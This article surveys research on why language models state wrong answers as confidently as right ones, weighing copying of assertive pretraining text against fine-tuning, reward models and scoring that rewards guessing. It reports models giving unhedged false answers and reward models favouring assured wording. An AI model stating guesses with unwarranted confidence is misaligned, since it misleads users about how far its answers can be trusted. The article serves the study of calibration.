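# Assertive text in pretraining data as a source of language models' uniform confidence

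## What a confident tone is and where in training it could come from

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions by generating text one fragment at a time. Some of their answers are false, and many of the false ones read just like the true ones. People who are guessing often say "I think" or "maybe", but language models do so less reliably. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that developers train the models on encyclopedias, news reports and web pages, which mostly state things flatly, and a model that learns to continue such text learns to state things flatly too. Other researchers attribute the confident tone to the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

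In early 2025, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools for the Columbia Journalism Review. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes how they gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The task was deliberately easy, since pasting any of the excerpts into Google brought up its source within the first three results. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the articles (67%), signalled doubt in 15 responses (7.5%), and never declined to answer, so at least 119 of its errors came with no warning. Microsoft's Copilot was the only tool that declined more questions than it answered. The testers ran each query once, on products that their makers have since replaced, so the figures illustrate unwarranted confidence better than they measure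 it today.

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, November 2026) measured this more carefully, using 142 factual questions and five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). Each question had two versions, one complete and one missing the detail that identifies its subject, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. When a question was incomplete, they asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and they hedged their wrong guesses about as rarely as their other wrong answers.

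Some tests show less uniform confidence. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) found that between 42% (Phi) and 70% (Claude) of incorrect answers to unanswerable questions mentioned the underlying problem. A defect in the question may be easier to flag than a gap in what a model has learned.

### The terms

An epistemic marker is a word or phrase that shows how strongly a writer commits to a claim. A hedge weakens the commitment, as in "The capital of Mauritania is probably Nouakchott." A booster strengthens it, as in "The capital of Mauritania is certainly Nouakchott." Some papers call these "weakeners" and "strengtheners". Naming a source also counts as a marker. A plain statement, such as "The capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott", has no marker.

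Researchers often find markers by searching for listed words. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses typical lists, with "might", "perhaps" and "probably" among the hedges and "clearly" and "definitely" among the boosters. The search has to skip a word that follows a negation, because "not clearly" doesn't strengthen a claim. Borderline words are harder to handle: Sadi and colleagues put "likely" in a middle category with plain statements, so some of their "unhedged" answers contain a weak hedge.

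A register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use. "Preheat the oven to 200 degrees" belongs to the register of recipes, and "pretty sure it's Nouakchott, I changed planes there once" belongs to the register of forum answers. The expository register is impersonal informational prose that states facts without presenting them as the writer's opinion, as in "Nouakchott is the capital and largest city of Mauritania." A reader can't tell from this register how thoroughly the writer checked the claim, if at all.

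### Why a plain statement counts as confident

A statement without a hedge may not express confidence. Readers could treat it as neutral and trust it only if it contains a booster. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested how people interpret plain statements.

Twenty-five participants in the United States imagined playing a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. The questions asked for the capitals of little-known countries, so that participants could not use their own knowledge. They saw only the opening words of each of Marvin's replies, such as "I think it's...", with the answer cut off, and then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. Each participant made this choice 106 times, with phrases that real chat models had often produced in an earlier part of the study.

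Participants relied on boosted openings 89.4% of the time, plain ones 86.3% and hedged ones 9.5%. In a study this small, the three-point difference between boosted and plain openings means little, but the gap of more than 75 points between plain and hedged openings is hard to dismiss. These participants treated openings that didn't mention certainty almost the same as openings that claimed it.

Reliance varied more between individual phrases, though each figure rests on about 25 judgments. People relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "Maybe it's" 16% and "I think it's" 44%. The figure for "It is likely it's" was 68%, which gives some support to Sadi and colleagues' decision not to count "likely" as a full hedge. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) used the same framework in several languages, and in each one people relied more on strong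 expressions than on weak or moderate ones.

Zhou and colleagues also had new groups of 25 play 50 rounds with full answers and feedback. When Marvin boosted its right answers and hedged its wrong ones, players chose correctly 97% of the time. Another group saw five wrong answers that were boosted during the first 20 rounds. Those players averaged 76% in the faulty rounds and only 86% in the sound ones. People can apparently use hedges and boosters well, but only if the markers match accuracy, and a few wrong boosted answers make their choices less accurate even in later rounds.

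### Two separate failures

"Models sound too confident" combines two complaints. The first is about the hedging rate, or how often text hedges, measured here as the share of answers that hedge. The second is about hedge informativeness, or how much more often hedged claims are wrong than unhedged ones. For example, suppose three hypothetical models each answer the same 100 questions, getting 60 right and 40 wrong.

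| Invented model | Hedged answers | Plain answers | Hedging rate | Wrong when hedged | Wrong when plain | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 (1 right, 4 wrong) | 95 (59 right, 36 wrong) | 5% | 80% | 38% | 42 points |
| B | 40 (24 right, 16 wrong) | 60 (36 right, 24 wrong) | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| C | 40 (8 right, 32 wrong) | 60 (52 right, 8 wrong) | 40% | 80% | 13% | 67 points |

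Suppose a reader double-checks every hedged answer and trusts the rest. With model A, the reader catches only 4 of the 40 errors, because the model's hedges tend to fall on wrong answers but are rare. With model B, the reader checks 40 answers and catches 16 errors, the same as the average from checking 40 answers at random. With model C, the reader also checks 40 answers but catches 32 errors. Training model A to hedge more often, without regard to which answers it hedges, would make it more like model B.

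Something close to model A exists. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) examined question-answering systems in which a model states what is true "as far as I know". With a Qwen model, those claims were right 79.9% of the time after "I am confident" or "certainly", 41.7% after "I believe" or "likely", and 28.3% after "not sure" or "possibly". Accuracy fell with expressed confidence, as it should, but the last two groups together made up only about 8% of answers, and 67% had no marker. Claims without a marker were right 58.7% of the time, so a reader who took them as confident would often have been wrong.

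The models that Sadi and colleagues tested show the same tendency. Their hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2%, a meaningful informativeness of about 24 points. The larger problem is that they hedged too rarely. The published percentages imply that they hedged in roughly 17% of their answers, while about 44% of their answers were wrong.

Many papers combine both properties into one score, the AUC (also written AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has more doubtful wording than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Sadi and colleagues report 0.56. *MRI-Eval* (2026), which tested four models on the physics and operation of MRI scanners, reports about 0.50 over 5,460 free-text answers and concludes that users cannot pick out the errors by their wording. That conclusion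 holds for users, but the score is ambiguous as a diagnosis. When hedges are rare, nearly every pair is a tie, which keeps the score close to 0.5 even if the hedges are informative. Models A and B have similar scores, 0.54 and 0.50, although only A's hedges deserve attention.

### Calibrated probabilities and calibrated wording

A language model computes a probability for every possible continuation of a text, so it can carry a numerical confidence that no reader sees. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, give the standard test of such numbers. A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

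P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p.

Of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.45, about 45 in 100 should be right.

This formula doesn't take wording into account. A model could give each of its answers to 100 hard questions a confidence of 0.6, get 60 of them right, and write all 100 as plain statements. Its probabilities would be perfectly calibrated, but its wording would not, because a reader would see the same plain statements at a confidence of 0.99.

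Wording is also harder to score, because words do not map neatly onto numbers. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. One could instead require only that a model use each word consistently, even if its meanings differ from people's. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this on 13 models and 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and taking the share that did not contradict it. They then averaged this confidence across all sentences containing a given uncertainty marker. The averages for different markers were similar, and the average for a given marker varied between datasets.

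A model that gives the same false answer in every sample will look certain, and wording that matched its internal confidence would still mislead. A model can therefore state an error confidently either because its internal confidence is too high or because that confidence is appropriately low but the wording doesn't show it.

### Where in training a tone could enter

Developers build a chat model in stages. In the first and by far the largest, the model reads a huge body of text and learns to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word. For every token, training reduces the loss

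−log p(next token | the text so far),

which is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually follows. The result is a base model. Tone falls under this rule exactly as facts do. If writers of a certain kind of article put a hedge at a certain point in 2 cases out of 100, the loss is lowest when the model gives hedges a probability of 2% there. Those 2% reflect the habits of the writers. The loss has no term for whether the model, left to complete the sentence by itself, would get the fact right. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) blames this mechanism for a model that wrote about time machines in the same authoritative tone as about real events: the encyclopedic register of Wikipedia rarely hedges, so the model rarely did either.

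The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains further on example answers written by people or other models and learns how an assistant replies. If the examples are brisk and confident, the model's replies will be too, including replies to questions on which it has little information.

Preference tuning trains a model on judgements of answers rather than on text to imitate. Human or model judges compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the chat model towards answers that score well. If judges prefer assured answers, or just mark down hesitant ones, the chat model's tone will become more confident even if nobody intended it. Zhou and colleagues found that one reward model scored hedged answers far below plain ones.

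If the confident tone comes from pretraining, the base model should already have it. If later stages create the tone, the base model should hedge more than the chat model built from it, or hedge more selectively where it is likely to be wrong. The low hedging rate and the weak link between hedges and errors may also have different causes. Assertive pretraining text might cause the first while preference tuning makes the second worse, or the other way round.

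## The case that models copy their tone from the text they read

The pretraining explanation uses one argument to account for both failures, the shortage of hedges and their weak link to errors. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Expository text rarely hedges.
2. The hedges it does contain don't show which writers are reliable.
3. Next-token training makes a model reproduce both habits.
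4. An assistant's answer to a factual question resembles expository text, so the model writes it in that register.
5. The model's answers therefore sound equally sure whether they are right or wrong.

Anyone with a large sample of human expository writing can check how often writers hedge and whether their hedges indicate how reliable a claim is. We can infer fairly directly from the next-token loss that training reproduces these habits.

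The claim that an answer resembles expository text needs more defence, because pretraining text also includes forums, letters and fiction, where people often say "I think". Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, notes that a base model given a question may answer it, add further questions, or remark that the question is important. Something has to make the model write like an encyclopedia rather than a forum. In a chat model, that is largely supervised fine-tuning, so even the purest version of the explanation depends partly on later training.

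### Whose doubt a hedge expresses

Suppose a biographer cannot find a composer's baptismal record and so writes that the composer "was probably born in 1741". A model that trains on this sentence learns something about when biographers write "probably", and it learns the same thing whether or not it could have supplied the year itself.

The model's own ignorance shows up in the probabilities it gives to different years, not in its tone. Suppose biographers hedge 2% of the sentences in which they give a birth date, whoever the subject is. Suppose also that a model has read about Clara Voss hundreds of times and gives her true date of birth a probability of 95%. It has seen the name Emil Tarn once, without a date, and can only infer that he was born in the 1870s, so it gives about 3,650 dates equal probability.

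Because biographers in this example hedge at the same rate whatever the date, the model's best prediction for each date d is

P(plain statement with date d) = 0.98 × P(d)

P(hedged statement with date d) = 0.02 × P(d).

Only P(d) reflects the model's ignorance about Emil. It spreads the probability thinly over 3,650 plain sentences, and more thinly still over 3,650 hedged ones. When the model writes, it draws one of these sentences. For both Emil and Clara, it will give a birthday without a hedge in 98 cases out of 100, but Emil's will almost certainly be wrong and Clara's will nearly always be right.

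Training would resist any attempt to hedge more about Emil. With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the nat. A continuation to which the model gave probability p costs −ln p nats, so a certainty costs nothing, an even chance costs 0.69 nats, and a one-in-a-hundred surprise costs 4.6. If the model predicts a hedge with probability q, and biographers hedge 2% of the time, its average loss on that choice is

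−0.02 ln q − 0.98 ln(1 − q).

This is lowest at q = 0.02, where it comes to about 0.10 nats. At q = 0.5 it is 0.69.

| Invented case | Probability of the true date | Loss on the date (nats) | Probability of a hedge | Average loss on the hedge (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2% | 0.10 |
| Emil | 1/3,650 | 8.20 | 2% | 0.10 |
| Emil, if the model hedges half the time | 1/3,650 | 8.20 | 50% | 0.69 |

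The model's loss on Emil's date is high because it hasn't learned the date, but hedging doesn't reduce that loss, because the training text continues with the biographer's date either way. A model that hedged half the time about Emil would be more useful to readers, but it would predict biographers' text less accurately, and further training would push its rate of hedging back towards 2%.

Even the 2% holds only if the software running the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. Software that always takes the most probable token would never produce the hedge.

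*Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a 2021 essay, gives an early and clear account of this mechanism. Behaviour cloning means training a system to imitate what people did in recorded demonstrations. The essay explains that a system with less information than its demonstrators will still ask questions only as often as they did, so it will in effect guess the missing facts and act as confidently as someone who had looked them up. The essay adds that a system with more information than its demonstrators will ask needless questions and act as if it were as ignorant as they were. Imitation therefore produces the demonstrators' level of confidence, which is too high where the model has learned less than they had and too low where it has learned more.

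The argument therefore depends less on how reliably writers hedge than on whether they hedge about the same things that the model has failed to learn. Even if biographers hedged exactly those dates that later turned out to be wrong, the model would still state Emil's birthday flatly, because his biographer had seen the record and the model had not. Hedges can thus track accuracy in human text without tracking it in a model's text.

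The same mismatch can arise in supervised fine-tuning, where a person writes the example answers. When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, it said plausible but false answers were hard to fix partly because the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, while the example reflects what its human author knows. John Schulman of OpenAI developed the point in a talk that Goldberg wrote up. If the model has already learned the fact in an example answer, training on it teaches the model to use what it has learned. If not, the model learns either that fact or, worse, a general habit of producing answers without a basis. Developers have no list of what a model has learned, so they can't sort the useful examples from the harmful ones.

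Readers of Goldberg's essay raised two objections. One argued that fine-tuning all of a model's weights also adds knowledge, and so resembles additional pretraining. Another pointed to results showing that InstructGPT, a sibling of ChatGPT, made things up less after supervised fine-tuning than its base model did. A third reader replied that those results pooled models of different sizes, but this reply was about the comparison with preference tuning, not the one with base models. Schulman argues that imitation could teach a model to bluff, but the InstructGPT results suggest that, on balance, imitation can still make a model invent less.

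### When copied hedges can still be informative

The birth-date example assumes that biographers hedge at the same rate for everyone, which is unlikely. They may hedge more about obscure people, because few records of them survive, and a model will have read little about those people for much the same reason.

Suppose that writers hedge 1% of birth dates for famous people and 20% for obscure ones. A model can learn to predict this by recognising a rare name, or a sentence about a minor 16th-century painter, without any access to its own knowledge. Suppose it then answers 100 questions about each group and gets 90 right for the famous people and 10 for the obscure. If it hedges at the same rates as the writers, it hedges 21 answers, of which about 18 are wrong (86%), and states 179 flatly, of which about 82 are wrong (46%). Its hedges are therefore a useful warning, but about 82 of its 100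 errors come without one. Sadi and colleagues found that current models' hedges were similarly informative but too rare.

Training examples can shape how models respond to unfamiliar questions. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) describes a multiple-choice experiment in which two models differed only in the answers attached to their unfamiliar training examples. Those answers were spread evenly across A, B, C and D for one model and split evenly between B and C for the other. The more unfamiliar a test question was, the closer each model's predictions came to the distribution of answers in its own unfamiliar examples. By the same process, a model that mostly saw hedged sentences about unfamiliar names could learn to hedge about such names. However, the experiment concerned fine-tuning, where researchers can choose the answers, whereas in pretraining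 nobody arranges the hedges to match what the model will fail to learn.

We might also expect the match to be poor because people mostly write about an obscure subject after looking it up. A local historian who has found Emil Tarn's birth certificate will state his date of birth flatly, even if few other people have heard of him.

In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) gave trivia questions to BlenderBot, an early Facebook chatbot trained mainly on Reddit discussions. It answered only 29% of them confidently. Most of its other replies expressed doubt or admitted ignorance, as one might expect of a model trained on forum threads. Only 14% of the confident answers were right, and the researchers reasonably concluded that the chatbot's tone was a poor guide to its accuracy.

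BlenderBot's overall accuracy was 4.8%, which implies that its less confident replies were right only about 1% of the time, so its confidence carried some information. Part of the accuracy gap between its more and less confident replies is automatic, because a reply that only admits ignorance can't be right. BlenderBot had also trained further on conversations after its Reddit stage. Still, the result fits the idea that hedging rates follow the register of the training text, and it suggests that copied hedges can be informative.

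A model that copies hedges can also hedge more on familiar questions than on unfamiliar ones. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* reports on a small model trained from scratch on Classical Chinese texts, with no later training. The model expressed uncertainty in 8.3% of its answers to familiar kinds of question and in only 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. This is probably because officials in these texts often begin with a polite formula such as "this foolish minister does not know" and then answer in confident detail. The model learned to use the formula where it fitted, and it did not fit questions about modern inventions. The comparison rests on seven snapshots of a single training run, so the difference is only suggestive. It does illustrate that a hedge in training text may express courtesy, in which case it reflects neither the writer's doubt nor the model's.

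### How a guess gains authority in a longer answer

The argument so far treats each hedge as a separate choice. Another argument concerns what happens after a model makes its first guess, and why it so rarely retracts it.

Someone other than the model wrote its training text, so each new sentence may contain information the model lacks. Suppose a hydrologist with thirty years' experience writes in a report that the standard instrument for braided rivers is the Halvorsen gauge (a device invented for this example). A model that has never seen the name can still infer that the gauge probably is standard, since a specialist would know, and that the rest of the report will probably treat it as standard. Both inferences make the following words easier to predict, so training reinforces a general habit of treating the text so far as evidence from a better-informed author.

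When a model generates text, its own earlier output becomes part of the text it continues. If it invents a device called the Halvorsen gauge in one sentence, it then treats that sentence as evidence, like any other text it reads. It goes on to describe, as if stating established fact, how the gauge works and who uses it.

Later training can make this worse. Developers want a chat model to answer as an expert would on any subject, and expert writing is the most reliable kind. The training therefore makes the model more likely to continue as if the text so far were true, including the parts it made up. It also makes retractions less likely, since experts rarely retract a claim in the middle of an article.

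Training examples that say "I don't know" in the right places are harder to write than expert answers, because the writer must find out what the model has learned as well as what is true. One possible remedy is to first train the model to answer like an expert, sample several of its answers to each question, and then train it to be more cautious wherever those answers were false or inconsistent with each other.

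Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, gave a formal account of the central error about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. Before any choice, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. If it then sees the expert open box 1, it should conclude that the prize is there:

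P(prize in box 1 | expert opens box 1) = 1.

Now the model has to choose for itself, without being told anything. It imitates the expert by picking a box at random. If it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it will again conclude with certainty that it has found the prize, although the true probability is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Their solution is to make the system treat its own actions differently from things it observes, so that

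P(prize in box 1 | the model itself opens box 1) = 1/2.

Writing a birthday for Emil Tarn is like opening a box. The biographer had seen the record, so the biographer's date was evidence of the real birthday, but the model's date is not. The error disappears if the model has the expert's information when it answers, which here would be the birth record. Ortega and colleagues show theoretically that imitation can go wrong in this way, but not how much of a chat model's confident tone comes from it.

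One of several objections to the wider argument is that it overstates how trustworthy experts are. It can be hard to check which method is standard in a research field, and a researcher may be promoting their own. This weakens the hydrologist example more than the argument, because even a dishonest author usually stays consistent. A model will still predict the text well if its predictions keep the Halvorsen gauge's status the same.

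It is also unclear which kind of text teaches a model not to retract. It might be good, informative text in general, which rarely contains retractions because writers make their corrections before publishing. Or it might be text by people who display their credentials, though there is no obvious reason why credentials should make writers less likely to correct themselves. The argument works without credentials as long as later training steers the model towards polished prose.

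Reasoning models are a more serious difficulty for the argument. Developers train these models to write out long working before they answer, and the models often stop and backtrack as they do so. In one published solution, OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, began a sentence that called for the degree of an expression, broke off, and worked the degree out. A model that only imitated a confident document would have filled in a number. The argument can accommodate this because it only predicts what happens when later training gives no clear signal against bluffing, and rewards for correct final answers give one. The example also shows that generated text can carry information, because writing out steps can bring up facts that a model has learned but would not otherwise have used. So the habit that the argument describes is a default that training can override. The doubts in a model's working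 may still not reach the answer that the user reads.

### Who holds the view, and how firmly

Few researchers attribute the confident tone to pretraining text alone. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* comes closest, claiming that the conventions of the training text entirely determine how often a model expresses uncertainty. Besides the Classical Chinese model, the study covered four English GPT-2 models and three Japanese ones, none with any training after pretraining. The GPT-2 models, trained on web pages linked on Reddit, expressed uncertainty in about 4% of their answers, and the Japanese models in less than 1%. No model expressed uncertainty significantly more often for unfamiliar questions.

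These results fit the explanation, but "entirely" goes too far. The models differ in language as well as in training text, and a search for listed words may miss more hedges in one language than in another. The study attributes the low Japanese rate to Wikipedia's register, but the Japanese models were also trained on CC-100, a large collection of ordinary web pages. Each GPT-2 model answered only 30 questions and each Japanese model only ten, too few to rule out a modest link between hedges and ignorance. The largest GPT-2 model hedged more on unfamiliar questions, 4.7% against 2.7%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. All of these models are also tiny by current standards, with at most 1.6 billion parameters.

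*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence but not how often that confidence is justified. The paper infers this from how training works, without testing it, as part of its case for building a different kind of model for numerical work.

Other researchers present copying as a possibility. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked five models to state their confidence as a percentage. Most replies lay between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, but the answers were right much less often. Because people also favour round numbers, Xiong and colleagues suggested that the models were "potentially imitating human patterns". The resemblance is some evidence of copying, but the preference for high, round numbers could also come from later training. Percentages that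 a model gives on request also differ from hedges that it adds unprompted. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, traced such percentages to training documents and concluded that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

The best-known statement of the idea comes from an experiment on a different question. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) measured how adding hedges (expressions of uncertainty) or boosters (expressions of certainty) to prompts changed the accuracy of a model's answers. GPT-3 answered correctly 47% of the time on average with hedged prompts and 40% with boosted ones. On one set of trivia questions, accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". One would expect the opposite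 if the model linked confident wording with correct answers. A possible reason is that, in text from question-and-answer sites in a pretraining dataset, boosters were more common in questions and hedges were more common in answers. The study concluded that these patterns "may suggest" that models mimic the language they have observed.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same results less cautiously, as suggesting that the confidence scores models produce are based on mimicking their training text. It drops the "may" and turns a finding about how models react to markers in a prompt into one about how they report their own confidence. The two could have the same cause, but the prompt experiments don't establish that.

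Ulmer and colleagues hold a broader version of this view. They think models' poorly calibrated confidence probably comes from biases in the training data, but they find such biases at every stage of training. Writers in different domains use different markers of certainty and doubt, so pretraining text already mixes their habits. Ulmer and colleagues also examined four collections of example answers and found more boosters than hedges in three of them, although many of the markers were ambiguous. They expect preference tuning to add to the effect. On this view, pretraining provides a starting point, and later stages push models further towards confidence.

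Zhou and colleagues, who ran the trivia game with Marvin in 2024, disagree about where overconfidence starts. They trace it to later training, particularly to a bias against uncertainty among the people who judge answers. Kaitlyn Zhou also led the 2023 study. The two positions are compatible if pretraining shapes how models interpret markers and later training determines how often they use them.

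### What the explanation predicts

The copying explanation makes five predictions that could turn out to be false.

1. Encyclopedias, news reports and informational web pages should hedge only a small share of their claims, and clearly less than forum posts do. If expository text hedges often, models have no flat tone to copy from it.

2. Hedged claims in human text should be wrong about as often as unhedged ones. For models, the more important test is whether hedges gather around facts that models fail to learn. If they do, pretraining alone could teach informative hedging.

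3. A base model should hedge about as often as human writers do in the register it is continuing, so the same model should hedge more in a forum thread than in an encyclopedia article. A chat model's answers should hedge about as often as its base model does in expository prose. A large drop from one to the other would point to later training.

4. A model's probabilities should separate facts it has learned from guesses, even where its wording doesn't, as with Clara and Emil. If the probabilities fail to separate them, the model has no doubt for its wording to leave out, and the errors need a different explanation.

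5. Changing the training text should change the tone. Adding hedges at random should raise the hedging rate without making the hedges more informative. They should become informative only if the new text hedges where the model's own knowledge is thin. If models keep the same tone after a substantial change in how their training text hedges, the copying explanation is wrong.

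## The case that later training creates the tone

Later training uses far less text than pretraining, but developers design it to change how a model answers, so it may be the source of the tone. One explanation is that judges mark down answers that express doubt during preference tuning, so the model stops hedging. Another is that developers test and train models with scoring that gives full marks for a lucky guess and none for admitting ignorance, so models learn to guess.

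### What judges notice

Raters often can't easily check an answer's facts, so they may go by how it sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this on 1,500 answers from five language models. Hidden instructions made some answers assertive and others cautious. One group of crowdworkers rated each answer's quality, another marked its errors, and a third rated how assertive it was. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

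Crowdworkers missed factual errors in all types of answers, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

Quality ratings also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), but this is weaker evidence because good answers may simply sound more assertive. The cautious instruction also told models to write as if they were unfamiliar with the topic, which could make answers worse in other ways, and it raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The finding about missed errors is stronger because it excludes refusals and compares the crowdworkers' judgments with a separate check.

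Hosking and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that preference tuning makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had tuned on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. But the models came from different developers and differed in many other ways.

If judges overlook errors in assured answers, preference tuning can make hedges rarer and does little to train a model to sound assured only when its answer is right.

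### From a slight preference to a heavy penalty

Zhou and colleagues looked for this bias in a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, and in the human choices used to train it. They gave the model questions about capitals with replies that consisted only of an opening, as in the game with Marvin. They also counted markers in the chosen and rejected texts of four preference datasets used to train the model.

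| Wording | Average reward score | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | not given | not given |
| Boosted | 0.82 | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Hedged | −1.86 | 4.47% | 5.02% |

The reward model gave plain openings much higher scores than openings that emphasised certainty, so it favoured sentences without confidence markers rather than displays of certainty. Chat models mostly write without such markers.

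The human choices also show a slight bias against hedging. Hedges were about 12% more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones. Zhou and colleagues report that, in direct comparisons, judges chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and favoured plain texts over boosted ones by the same margin.

We can compare the two gaps by putting them on one scale. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers with the formula

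P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

The reward model's average scores for plain and hedged openings differ by 5.89, which corresponds to plain wording winning 99.7% of the time. If "9% less often" means that hedged texts won 45.5 comparisons in 100 and plain texts won 54.5, a gap of 0.18 would be enough to reflect that preference. The reward model's gap is more than 30 times as large.

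The judges' average preference therefore can't explain the penalty by itself. Part of the difference is probably that Zhou and colleagues gave the reward model only an opening to score, while the judges had compared complete texts, in which one "may" could appear among many useful sentences.

An opening such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's" may also resemble a refusal. In another part of their study, Hosking and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 900 texts while a separate group marked ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered it much less. Judges may strongly dislike admissions of ignorance but hardly mind a "perhaps" in the middle of a paragraph, and a count that pools the two would hide the difference.

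The penalty may also come partly from pretraining. Developers usually build a reward model out of a language model, so it starts with what that model learned about text. If good answers in the pretraining text rarely open with "maybe", a reward model could score such openings low after training on very few judgements about them. Nobody has determined whether the OpenAssistant model's penalty comes from pretraining, from the judgements, or from both. The model is also old and small, so its exact scores are a poor guide to current reward models.

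### Why a slight preference may be enough

Preference tuning doesn't need a heavy penalty to remove most hedges. Developers usually tune a model towards high scores while limiting how far it drifts from its starting point. In the standard formula, β sets the strength of that limit, and the best the model can do is to multiply its odds of hedging by

e^(−score gap / β).

With the judges' gap of 0.18 and a β of 0.1, this is about one sixth, so a model that hedged 20% of its answers would hedge 4% after training. With the reward model's gap of 5.89, it would almost never hedge. Real training stops short of this ideal, and chat models still hedge, but the calculation shows how a bias barely visible in the data could produce a large change in tone.

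The same calculation predicts that a uniform bias against hedges will make them rarer but leave them about as informative. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and hedges 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If judges dislike hedges equally on right and wrong answers, tuning reduces the overall hedging rate from 18% to just under 4%. Both before and after tuning, hedged answers are wrong 32 to 33 percentage points more often than plain ones. The tuned model resembles those that Sadi and colleagues tested, which rarely hedged but whose hedges were informative.

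The preference data also pose a problem for this explanation, because about 95% of the rejected texts had no hedge either. The judges' choices can't have caused this, since the texts already existed when the judges compared them. The lack of hedging must have an earlier source, unless the texts came from models that had already gone through preference tuning.

### Changing the reward model

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied stated confidence scores rather than hedges. Their design has the advantage of holding the answer constant. They took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). They gave the answers to a reward model and to a chat model trained directly on preference pairs, whose probabilities can therefore serve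 as rewards.

When two copies of an answer differed only in the added confidence score, both models consistently rewarded the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. When the bad answer had the high score and the good answer had the low one, the models favoured the bad answer substantially more often than they had without scores.

Leng and colleagues also compared two chat models with the same models before preference tuning. The earlier versions gave a range of confidence scores, while the tuned versions mostly gave scores near the top of the scale.

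The best evidence of cause and effect comes from the researchers' attempt to repair the bias. They trained a reward model further so that it scored good answers higher when stated with high confidence and bad answers higher when stated with low confidence. They then tuned two copies of a Llama model on the same prompts, one with the original reward model and one with the repaired version. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) was 22.2 points with the original reward model and 12.1 with the repaired one. On SciQ, a set of science questions, it was 9.6 with the original and 2.7 with the repaired one. Accuracy differed by less than one point on both sets. Both copies had the same pretraining, so the reward model must have caused the difference in stated confidence.

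The repair mostly lowered confidence whether or not the answer was correct, and did less to make confidence informative. On CommonsenseQA, the AUC for stated confidence, where 0.5 is chance level, was 0.59 before any preference tuning, 0.51 after tuning with the original reward model, and 0.56 with the repaired one.

Leng and colleagues describe ordinary preference tuning as bad for calibration, but their results are more mixed. Preference tuning reduced the Llama model's calibration error in 9 of 12 comparisons. Accuracy rose in all nine, and a model that always states 90% confidence becomes better calibrated when it is right more often. Ulmer and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which stated percentages became better calibrated after preference tuning. A bias towards high scores need not worsen every measure of calibration.

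### Why guessing beats admitting ignorance

The other explanation does not depend on anyone's preferences about wording. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates, all wrong. The explanation has to account for why the model answered despite that instruction.

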